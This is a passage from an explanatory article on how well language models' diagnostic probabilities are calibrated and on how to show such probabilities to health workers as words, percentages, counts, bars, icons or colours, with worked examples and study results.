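The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, often ten of them, and compares what the model stated with what happened in each bin:

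- ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share that were right − average stated probability|

Suppose a system makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them a probability of 90%, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a probability of 60%, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, so the stated probabilities are off by 6 percentage points on average.

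By this measure, a conventional classifier that Gao and colleagues trained was off by 9 points for sepsis, 2 for irregular heartbeat and 10 for heart failure. The percentages in the answers of Mistral-7B, the smaller of the two language models, were off by 27, 43 and 59 points. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other patients at the same hospital.

ECE does not show whether a system's probabilities are too high or too low, so researchers often also report the average stated probability minus the share of right answers. It also does not show whether the probabilities are useful. A system that gave every such child a 45% chance of malaria would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone decide which children to treat.

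### How well current models do

The strongest models are somewhat overconfident. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on 915 difficult published cases, each with four possible diagnoses. The model chose the right diagnosis in 82.4% of cases but gave its choices an average probability of 90.8%, about 8 points too high. It gave a probability of 90% or more in 71% of cases and was right in 91% of those.

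The gap was wider on 1,373 examination questions, where GPT-6 Sol gave its answers an average probability of 97.3% but got 82.7% right. When it gave an answer a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41.1% of the time. Much of the gap comes from 162 trick questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose that answer 8.6% of the time, so these questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors.

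The rheumatology cases show the same weakness in diagnosis. When the list of candidates included the right diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol gave its answers an average probability of 81.4% and was right in 76.9% of cases, and all 23 of its answers at 90% or above were right. In another 18 cases the list left out the right diagnosis, so every answer was wrong, yet six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one of these answers a probability of 90% or more. When Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it. The probability left over for unlisted diagnoses is therefore probably the least reliable number a language model can give. For the three-year-old, that is the 30% for "something else", which includes meningitis.

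Smaller models' probabilities are less reliable. On the same cases, Gemma 4 12B, which runs on a laptop, stated 66.7% confidence on average and was right 40.4% of the time. The offline tool that Walusimbi and colleagues built for sub-Saharan Africa had an ECE of 0.275, meaning its probabilities were off by 27.5 points on average, and its calibration was worst for the most dangerous conditions. Its screen therefore relies mainly on rank order, a bar and a severity label, and gives the percentage a minor role, which seems right given the size of the error.

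Confidence ratings can also be too uniform to be useful. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their first diagnosis from one to five. The ratings averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for each model, varied little from case to case, and had little relation to how sure dermatologists were about the same pictures. When the models gave a rating of five, Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47% of the time. A hurried reader can't use such ratings to tell which patients need a second opinion.

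Models can be overconfident outside medicine too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test on general questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. But *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, while GPT-4o and its smaller version were overconfident. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model estimated the risk of one complication after a brain haemorrhage fairly well. Its calibration was weakest overall in the last of three phases, when a stated 35% corresponded to a true risk of about 28%. Predicting one outcome in a narrow group of patients is much easier than spreading probability over every cause of fever.

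### Early in the case

Most tests give the model the whole case at once, but health workers use its advice while they are still gathering facts. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 textbook cases step by step, from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, all 21 models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. However, failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

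The 80% failure rate overstates how often models misjudged individual diagnoses. The questions asked models to select every diagnosis that applied, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all eight right only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time, so it fails 83% of the time. Rao and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are no longer the latest. The differential was still the weakest of the five steps under the same scoring rule, so it probably is harder for models. However, the study measured only whether lists were complete and correct, and did not ask for probabilities.

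*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), a newer study with a fairer score, had a similar result. It tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases, chosen because the model could solve them when given all the facts. When the model had to request facts one at a time, it had the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. A quarter of its requests were for information it already had. When it could look back over the complete case and pick the three most useful facts, it was right in 73.5% of cases. An early percentage therefore depends on which facts someone happened to collect, and a screen can help by naming the next fact to collect.

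Extra reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 cases one fact at a time and let models choose when to commit to a diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, seven models committed before the facts were sufficient in 94% to 99.7% of cases. Calibration error rose in all seven, from 31 to 74 points for Qwen3.8-27B. In *Jev in Medicine*, by contrast, reasoning slightly improved GPT-6 Sol's calibration, probably because the cases were presented complete and gave it no chance to answer too early. When Feng and colleagues gave the same early facts in a different order, between 29% and 53% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model, though a mother should get the same answer whether she mentions the cough or the fever first.

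ConfiDx instead leaves out percentages. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, call a diagnosis uncertain when the patient's notes do not meet the published criteria for it. They deleted some of the evidence from half of a set of hospital notes, then trained four open models on the notes to diagnose the patient, recognise when the evidence was incomplete and explain what was missing. Before training, the models scored at most 5.7% at recognising uncertain notes, largely because they treated notes as complete. After training they scored 59% to 66%, and about 47% on diseases they had not seen in training. Doctors who used ConfiDx on 200 cases recognised uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26% better, although their diagnoses were hardly more accurate.

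Real cases are uncertain in messier ways than a note with one sentence deleted. But a health worker who reads "the criteria for pneumonia are not met because nobody has counted the breaths" knows to count them, and wouldn't know that from "40%". The method only works for illnesses with clear criteria, and Zhou and colleagues included only diseases that have them.

A model's average results can hide overconfidence in cases where the evidence conflicts. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested gpt-4.1-nano on 45 artificial cases, each in three wordings, in which the patient had either Alzheimer-type decline or memory trouble caused by depression. Overall the model was underconfident, with 93.5% right answers and an average confidence of 78.4%, and its confidence fell when information was missing. But in cases that leaned moderately towards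 Alzheimer's and contained conflicting signs, its confidence was still 72.8% while its accuracy was 44.4%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 44.4% is four right answers out of nine and the model is small and fairly old.

A patient's mistaken belief can also make a model less accurate. The six older models in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* lost between 7 and 39 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated patient favoured a wrong diagnosis, and more than a third of their errors repeated that diagnosis. Telling the models to guard against bias helped little. Having a separate reasoning model make the diagnosis from the finished conversation recovered 10 to 39 points for most of them. A percentage attached to a diagnosis that the patient supplied is unlikely to be well calibrated, though the study did not measure confidence.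 For the three-year-old, the software could collect the findings from fixed questions before it reads what the parent thinks is wrong.

### The same child in a different clinic

When a well-calibrated model moves to a district where an illness is rarer, its probabilities for that illness become too high. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

- Correct odds = stated odds × (odds of the illness here ÷ odds of the illness where the system learned)

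In the invented clinic, 36% of children with fever and cough have malaria, and a child who also breathes fast has a 45% chance of it. If the same software is used in a highland clinic where only 5% of children with fever and cough have malaria, it will still show 45% for a child who breathes fast, but the correct probability is about 7%. The correction multiplies the stated odds (0.818) by the odds of malaria in the highland clinic (0.053) and divides by the odds in the first clinic (0.563), which gives odds of 0.077. This formula assumes that children with malaria show the same signs at the same rates in both clinics, and that the same holds for children without malaria, which is only roughly true.

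A language model learns how common illnesses are from text, not from the patients of a particular clinic, and text may cover rare and dramatic illnesses out of proportion to how often they occur. If the model's percentages do not fall as illnesses get rarer, its error grows. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, which was furthest off for heart failure, the least common of their three conditions.

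A model can also be well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another. Jev, the model that returns a probability instead of text, was almost perfectly calibrated on 172 rheumatology exam questions in English: its average probability was 91.9%, and 91.9% of its answers were correct. On the case descriptions, its average probability was 65.9%, but only 50% of its answers were correct. A vendor's calibration chart based on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the model's probabilities will be for patients.

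Developers can recalibrate a model by fitting a curve that maps its stated probabilities to observed frequencies. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* describes language models whose raw probabilities were almost all near 0 or 1. After recalibration, their errors were comparable to those of conventional methods. The choice of curve matters because one common technique, Platt calibration, compressed all the probabilities into a narrow range and, on two of the three datasets, made them less useful for decisions than the raw ones.

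Recalibrating a model requires patients whose true diagnosis is known, and clinics with few tests have few such patients. A district would have to follow up about 380 children with the same signs to estimate a 45% probability to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, and about 9,500 to get within 1 point.

### What rounding costs

Hardly any clinic has 9,500 such children on record, so "44.7%" would be false precision, meaning a number stated more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. The Brier score shows how much a rounder number gives up. For one prediction, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient has the illness and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the screen shows q, the average score is:

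- p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²
- = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the true probability of an illness is p and the user is shown q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable because we don't know which patients have the illness. The second is the error added by showing the wrong number. If the true probability is 37%, the first term is 0.2331, and showing 40% adds 0.03², or 0.0009. Rounding the true probability to the nearest ten percentage points adds at most 0.05², or 0.0025.

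Poor calibration can add far more error than rounding. GPT-6 Sol's average gap of 8.4 points on the 915 cases implies an average squared error of at least 0.0071. The tool built by Walusimbi and colleagues had an ECE of 0.275, which implies an average squared error of at least 0.076, about 30 times the most that rounding to tens could add.

The Brier score barely penalizes rounding a small probability to zero. If the chance of meningitis is 2% and the screen rounds it to 0%, the expected score worsens by 0.02², or 0.0004, less than half as much as when 37% is rounded to 40%. But a health worker who reads 0% is being told that the child cannot have meningitis. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, so it becomes infinite if the screen showed 0% and the child does have meningitis.

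| True probability | Shown on the screen | Added to the average Brier score | Added to the average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 2% | 0% | 0.0004 | Infinite |

A sensible rule is to round to the nearest five percentage points in the middle of the scale and to the nearest whole number below 5%, and never to round a dangerous illness to zero. Whether 2% is enough to refer the child is a separate calculation, which depends on the harm of missing the illness. Rounding must come after all other calculations and preserve the totals. The child's four exclusive states of 30%, 25%, 15% and 30%, rounded to the nearest ten with halves going up, become 30%, 30%, 20% and 30%, which total 110%.

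There is good evidence that rounding probabilities too far makes them less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into the coarse categories that intelligence analysts use, such as seven grades from remote to nearly certain. Accuracy fell consistently, and the best forecasters lost the most, so the finer detail in a good forecaster's estimates carries information.

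This conflict is smaller than it seems. By the formula above, rounding always loses some accuracy on average. With seven equal categories, each about 14 points wide, the loss is about 0.0017 per forecast, eight times as much as from rounding to the nearest five. The forecasters had also practiced and learned how their earlier forecasts turned out, which is how people learn to tell 37% from 40%. A language model that is 8 points too confident on average has not shown that it can make that distinction. Finer numbers are justified if a system's calibration has been checked on local patients. In any case, the software should keep the unrounded values for its own calculations.

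### How readers take decimals and ranges

Extra digits affect readers as well as scores. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable and Recalled Better When Expressed as Integers* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 3,422 adults saw a made-up risk with between zero and three decimal places. They found whole numbers most believable and remembered them best, though the differences were small. The readers were lay people at a computer with no patient in front of them. But the decimals had no advantage, and someone who has to repeat the number over a radio has good reason to prefer "45" to "44.7".

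Precise numbers can also be too persuasive. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people took a more precise estimate as a sign that the adviser was more confident, and preferred that adviser. This is in tension with the finding that decimals made a risk slightly less believable, but the two studies measured different things, and neither tested clinicians reading an AI system's output. Both results count against showing digits that the evidence does not support.

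A range such as "35% to 55%" shows how uncertain an estimate is. The very wide confidence interval that Bottomley and colleagues found for chest indrawing shows why that can matter. Suppose a child with a positive malaria test and no indrawing has a 33% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.5). With indrawing, the central estimate, which multiplies the odds by 18, gives 90%, but the ends of the interval give 49% and 99%. A reader shown only "90%" would not know that the probability could be anywhere in that range.

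The health worker can often ignore the range, for example if antibiotics are the right treatment at both 49% and 99%. The range matters when the right action differs between its two ends, because then a further test or a call to a specialist is worth the time. Readers can also misunderstand a range, for instance as the spread between mild and severe patients, so it needs a plain label such as "based on few local cases". The range also has to come from data. A language model that writes "35% to 55%" when asked for a range generates those two numbers the same way it generates a single percentage.

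Developers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using numbers on topics such as unemployment and migration. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when words rather than a numerical range conveyed the uncertainty.

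A later study found that statements about the quality of evidence had a larger effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), people who were told that the evidence for wearing eye protection was of low quality trusted the information less and were less inclined to act on it. That is arguably the right response to poor evidence, and in a clinic it may be the purpose of the label. But the label is a problem when the advice is sound enough to act on and a frightened parent hears only "low quality".

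### What developers ask for and what benchmarks reward

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that cover uncertainty. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It calls for models to express uncertainty that should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. It allows percentages where the uncertainty can be quantified, but warns that they can sound awkward in conversation.

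When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, not just on their ranking. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. A model that is right with probability p should then answer confidently if p is above 80%, hedge if p is between 67% and 80%, and otherwise give no answer. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10 instead, the threshold for answering confidently rises to about 95%. The developers of a medical product have to choose these values, and the rule only works if the model's estimate of p is reasonably accurate.

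Anthropic's constitution (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It says Claude should be calibrated and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It also treats needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as faults. So both companies object to too much hedging as well as too little.

Models do not always express uncertainty accurately, especially when they rewrite somebody else's judgement. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents with labelled levels of uncertainty. With ordinary instructions, all three kept the original level less than half the time when they summarised or revised a text. They turned roughly two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims. If the health worker's screen shows "possible pneumonia" and a second model writes the handover note, the hospital doctor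 may read "pneumonia". Software can avoid this by copying the probability into the note as data, so no model rewrites it.

Excessive hedging is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it contains no false statement. "It could be malaria, pneumonia, meningitis or something else, please see a doctor" is true of the three-year-old and of nearly every other feverish child in the district. The Brier score penalises this hedging. A system that answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a calibrated 2% for meningitis would average about 0.02. If a clinic referred every child about whom the system hedged, its only vehicle would fill with children who did not need referral.

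HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025), a prominent benchmark from OpenAI, tests this with 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians (262 in all) wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain or avoid, and a language model adds or deducts points according to those criteria. One of the benchmark's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. Replies earn points for hedging or asking a question when the facts or the science leave room for doubt, and for answering plainly when they don't. For the child, a good reply would ask for a malaria test result and the breathing rate before offering a diagnosis.

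Rao and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type use language models to generate the cases and the scoring rubrics, which casts doubt on their realism. This is partly fair for HealthBench, because many of its conversations were synthetic and the grader is a model, but physicians wrote the criteria. A more basic limit is that the patients are not real, so there are no outcomes to compare a percentage with. HealthBench can reward a reply for sounding suitably unsure, but it cannot be used to check whether a stated probability of 45% should have been 7%.

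## Words, percentages, frequencies and pictures compared

Software can show the same probability as a word, a number or a picture. The formats differ in how accurately people read them and how alarming they seem. The three-year-old with fever, cough and fast breathing has a 45% chance of malaria and a 2% chance of meningitis, which could appear as:

| Format | Malaria | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|
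| Word | "Probably" | "Very unlikely" |
| Percentage | 45% | 2% |
| Count out of 100 | 45 in 100 children like this | 2 in 100 children like this |
| 1 in X | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |
| Bar on a track 60 mm long | 27 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Grid of 100 icons | 45 coloured | 2 coloured |
| Colour | Amber | Green if colour means likelihood, red if it means danger |

Most of the evidence on these formats comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed 316 articles, published up to 2020, on presenting health probabilities to patients and the public. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) cover how accurately people read a single probability in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, and how large it seems, how people feel about it and what they intend to do in *Part 2*. They grade the evidence for each comparison as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient.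 A strong grade requires at least two credible findings that agree, while a single highly credible finding counts as weak. Neither part covers reading time, so the project cannot show which format is fastest.

### What people take "probably" to mean

In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) combined 33 studies of lay people reading probability words in English. In 24 of them, people gave the number they thought a word meant.

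| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | Not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | Not reported |

"Probably malaria" would therefore suggest a chance of about 70% to the average reader, but the child's chance is 45%. "Probably malaria or pneumonia" would be accurate, because 70 in 100 such children have at least one of them. "Possibly malaria" would suggest a chance close to 45% on average, but the study averages for "possible" differ by 25 percentage points. Calling the child's 2% chance of meningitis "rare" would make meningitis seem about five times as likely as it is.

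Official definitions of words like "rare" don't help readers who don't know them. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so readers' average interpretation of 10% is at least 100 times too high. In two studies of these labels, with 1,053 participants, about 70% of people gave a number outside the official range. Most of the research used questionnaires about hypothetical cases, but hurried readers seem unlikely to interpret the words more consistently.

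There is strong evidence that the Commission's words make side effects seem more likely or more worrying than the matching numbers do. Other words also change how large a risk seems, but Ancker and colleagues could not predict in which direction. In eight of ten findings, words influenced people's intentions, such as whether to take a drug, more than numbers did. Many of these findings concern small risks of side effects, so they may not apply to a diagnosis with a probability near 50%.

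### What words and ranges imply

Probability words can convey more than a probability. Some direct attention to the chance that something is true and others to the chance that it isn't, according to research reviewed in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022). "It is possible that the child has malaria" leads people to think of reasons to treat, while "it is doubtful that the child has malaria" leads them to think of reasons not to. In an experiment cited by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), nearly three times as many people endorsed a treatment described as having "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

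Politeness also affects the choice of word. A doctor may tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant while believing that it probably is. Patients often realise this, but those who take the word literally are misled. A language model trained on human writing may do the same, in which case its "possibly" would indicate a higher probability for cancer than for a cold.

Words can also be ambiguous when there are more than two options. "An even chance" means 50% if the only options are malaria and no malaria. But Teigen points out that in a raffle where everyone holds one ticket, an even chance is much less than 50%. Someone who reads that the child has "an even chance of malaria, pneumonia, both or neither" may reasonably take this to mean 25% for each.

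The wording of a range can also bias the reader. "At least 35%" and "at most 55%" are both true of a probability between 35% and 55%, but the first makes malaria sound likely and the second makes it sound doubtful. Showing both ends avoids this. The width of a range can also affect how expert the source seems, regardless of its actual expertise.

### Putting the number beside the word

Several organisations have published scales that assign a range of probabilities to each word or phrase. On the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale, malaria and pneumonia would both be "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) for this child. "Something else" would be "unlikely" (10% to 33%), although it is the answer for 30 children in 100. Meningitis would be "extremely unlikely" (1% to 5%). On NATO's scale, "even chance" covers 40% to 60% and "unlikely" covers 10% to 40%. A medic who learned one scale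 could therefore misread an AI system that uses another.

EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* warns against expressing probability in words alone. It cites research on the UN climate panel's scale, in which readers' interpretations of different terms overlapped widely and sometimes reversed the terms' intended order. Giving readers the table that converts the terms to numbers helped only slightly.

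*Verbal probabilities* tests where to put the numbers that define probability words. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. Others could click a link to a table of official ranges, see the range by moving the mouse over the word, or read it in brackets after the word. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

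Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range:

- Overlap = width of the part that both ranges share ÷ width from the lowest end of either to the highest end of either

The official range for "likely" is 55% to 80%. If a reader answers 60% to 90%, the two ranges share 20 points and together cover 35, so the overlap score is 57%. The score is negative if the ranges don't overlap.

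| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with the range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people who could open the table or the hover text ever did. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. These people were at a computer with no emergency, so a health worker treating a sick child is even less likely to tap a word for its definition. The bracketed range clearly worked best, but partly because people could copy the answer from the sentence. Surprisingly, 18% of the best estimates still fell outside the range.

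*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers given numbers, with or without words, agreed more closely with the official scale and distinguished low from high probabilities better than readers given words alone. If a number is on the screen, adding a word improves accuracy little. The word may still reassure people who dislike numbers, but most people seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words.

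Doctors' preferences are more divided. In *Medicine in words and numbers* (Witteman, Renooij and Koele, 2007), 86 Dutch general practitioners estimated probabilities for short case descriptions on scales marked with words, numbers or both. The least experienced quarter mostly preferred words, while the most experienced mostly preferred numbers. The type of scale made no significant difference to their estimates in any of the 12 simple cases. Estimates for the same patient varied much more between doctors, with standard deviations of 7 to 33 percentage points. Because the doctors were giving probabilities rather than reading them, the result mainly shows that they can express their own judgement in either format.

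The same researchers provide a rare measurement of speed. Specialists using the combined scale to estimate probabilities for a computer model of oesophageal cancer gave 150 to 175 an hour, or one every 21 to 24 seconds. That is fast for expert judgement, but a community health worker who needed 20 seconds to interpret each line of a five-line list would spend 100 seconds on it.

### Percentages and counts out of 100

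People judge "45%" and "45 in 100" to be about equally large. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong. Five of six findings showed no significant difference, and the effect in the sixth might have come from its layout. The evidence on which format people identify or remember better is inconsistent. One highly credible finding favours percentages, two moderately credible findings conflict with each other, and another shows no difference.

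Earlier research reached a different conclusion. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings* cites a systematic review by the same researchers, in which people understood "15 out of 100" better than "15%". That review included health professionals and policymakers, while *Making Numbers Meaningful* covered only patients and the public. *Beyond Fracture Probability* still recommends "X out of 100 people like you". Any difference in understanding between the two formats is probably small, since it doesn't appear consistently.

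One practical advantage of counts is that they make it natural to say who the 100 are. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* explains that "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" doesn't identify the group to which the 10% applies. Similarly, some people take a "30% chance of rain" to mean rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, when it means rain on about 30% of days with a forecast like this one. "Malaria 45%" could also be misread as how severe the malaria is, or how confident the software is. "Of 100 children like this, 45 have malaria" rules out both misreadings, and so does "45% of children like this have malaria".

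There is moderate evidence that people judge a bad outcome to be more likely when they read the chance that it happens than when they read the chance that it doesn't. "55 in 100 children do not have malaria" may therefore make treatment seem less necessary than "45 in 100 children have malaria", although both state the same fact. A list that used one wording for some illnesses and the other for the rest would be especially misleading.

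### Why natural frequencies help with test results

Much of the enthusiasm for counts comes from research on a harder task, which is working out what a test result means. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* gives the example of an illness that affects 1% of people and a test with 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is:

- (1% × 90%) ÷ (1% × 90% + 99% × 9%) = 0.9% ÷ 9.81% = 9%

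Natural frequencies, which are counts from one group of people as it divides into smaller groups, make it easier to work out how likely someone with a positive test is to be ill. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people are ill, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, are ill.

The counts help because they already include how common the illness is. The 90% and the 9% apply to groups of very different sizes, and a reader who compares them directly will conclude that a positive test almost proves illness. With the counts 9 and 89, the reader only has to add and divide. Replacing the percent signs with "in 100" doesn't have this effect. "90 in 100 ill people and 9 in 100 healthy people test positive" leaves out how many people are ill, so the reader still has to do all the multiplication.

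McDowell and Jacobs (2016) reviewed twenty years of such experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, and natural frequencies improved people's answers. But only 24% of people solve such problems even with natural frequencies, and Weber, Binder and Krauss examine why in a paper in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019).

Natural frequencies may not help users read a finished probability. When the screen shows a 45% chance of malaria, the software has already done the calculation that natural frequencies would simplify. Some researchers apply the term to any "X out of 100", which makes the findings look contradictory. Partly for this reason, Ancker and colleagues reserve it for counts used to reason from a test result.

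Natural frequencies may be worse than percentages for some questions about joint probabilities, the chances that two things are both true. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* describes an experiment in which people worked out joint probabilities from five kinds of display. Percentages led to better answers than natural frequencies in three of them: plain text, a two-by-two table and a net diagram, which links the groups in a network. The chance that the child has both malaria and pneumonia is a joint probability, which is another reason to print the 15%.

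Natural frequencies are most useful when a health worker does a test but the software cannot update the list with the result, for example because nobody has time to enter it. Before the test, the screen could show: "Of 100 children like this, 45 test positive for malaria, and 15 of those 45 also have pneumonia."

### "1 in 2"

The "1 in X" format is a poor choice for a list of diagnoses because it cannot express most large probabilities with whole numbers. Malaria at 45% is 1 in 2.2 and pneumonia at 40% is 1 in 2.5, so a screen that uses whole numbers might show "1 in 2" for both. The format has no whole-number value between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%), so the 70% chance of malaria or pneumonia would have to be shown as one of those.

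The "1 in X" format also makes risks seem larger. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong because, in 16 of 22 findings, people judged a "1 in X" risk as larger or more worrying than the same risk in another format. There is moderate evidence that the format also makes people more inclined to act. A designer might want that effect for meningitis and write "1 in 50" instead of "2%", but readers would then have to convert between formats to compare it with diagnoses given in percentages. If every diagnosis uses "1 in X", all of them seem more alarming.

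Risks written as "1 in X" are also harder to compare, because a bigger number means a smaller chance. Weak evidence suggests that people find the larger of two risks more easily when both are "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" than when both are "1 in X". Two highly credible findings support this, but two others show no difference.

### Bars, icons and colours

There is strong evidence that a risk seems larger when a picture shows only the people affected, such as 4 coloured figures alone, than when it shows those 4 among 100. Similarly, if an app stretches its longest bar across the whole screen, malaria at 45% looks nearly certain, so each bar needs a visible track that ends at 100%. The 2% bar for meningitis would then be 1.2 mm long on a phone, which is accurate but easy to miss.

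People calculate better from bars with number labels than from bars or numbers alone, but it is unclear whether bars make a risk seem larger than numbers do. If bars are used, labelling them with numbers seems safest, especially since 45% and 40% are hard to tell apart at a glance on unlabelled bars.

Icon arrays show the whole group, usually as a grid of 100 figures with some coloured in. A risk seems smaller in such a grid than as a number, according to evidence that Ancker and colleagues grade as strong. This grade looks generous, because only 7 of the 12 findings showed the effect and the other 5 showed no difference. Adding a grid to a count already on the screen doesn't change how large the risk seems or how worried people are, and the evidence for that is strong and more consistent.

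Icons may be easier to read than written counts. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated information about breast cancer and high blood pressure as less difficult when they saw it as icons, and their judgements followed differences in probability more closely. There is strong evidence that people remember human-shaped icons better than blocks, and moderate evidence that they find the largest risk more easily when the coloured icons are grouped instead of scattered.

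A grid can also show at a glance that two diagnoses overlap, without any arithmetic. For the three-year-old, 30 of 100 figures could be one colour for malaria only, 25 another colour for pneumonia only, 15 both colours for both illnesses, and 30 grey for neither. But 100 figures take up much of a phone screen, and users are unlikely to count them in an emergency.

Research on bus arrival times suggests a smaller version. A quantile dotplot shows an uncertain time as a small number of dots along a timeline, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so if three lie before 8:05, a traveller can count them to find that the bus has a 15% chance of arriving by then. Such displays have improved people's decisions about when to catch a bus. A diagnosis has no timeline, but the child's case can be shown with 20 figures: 6 with malaria only, 3 with both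 illnesses, 5 with pneumonia only and 6 with neither. At 2%, meningitis would take up less than half a figure, so a dangerous but unlikely illness would need its own line.

Colour is the quickest format to notice and the least precise. Neither part of Making Numbers Meaningful covers colour alone as a way of stating a probability, so the closest evidence is about labels. One highly credible finding is that adding "normal" or "positive" to a test result amplifies people's reactions to it, in either direction. Colour probably has a similar effect, since it also suggests how to feel about the number beside it.

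Colour can show either how likely a diagnosis is or how dangerous it is. If red means likely, meningitis appears green because it is unlikely, and if red means dangerous, a cold appears green even though it is much more likely than meningitis. Many health workers already read traffic-light colours as instructions about urgency, so using them for likelihood would risk a serious mistake. Some people also cannot tell red from green, so a colour always needs a word beside it.

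### What carries over to a list of diagnoses

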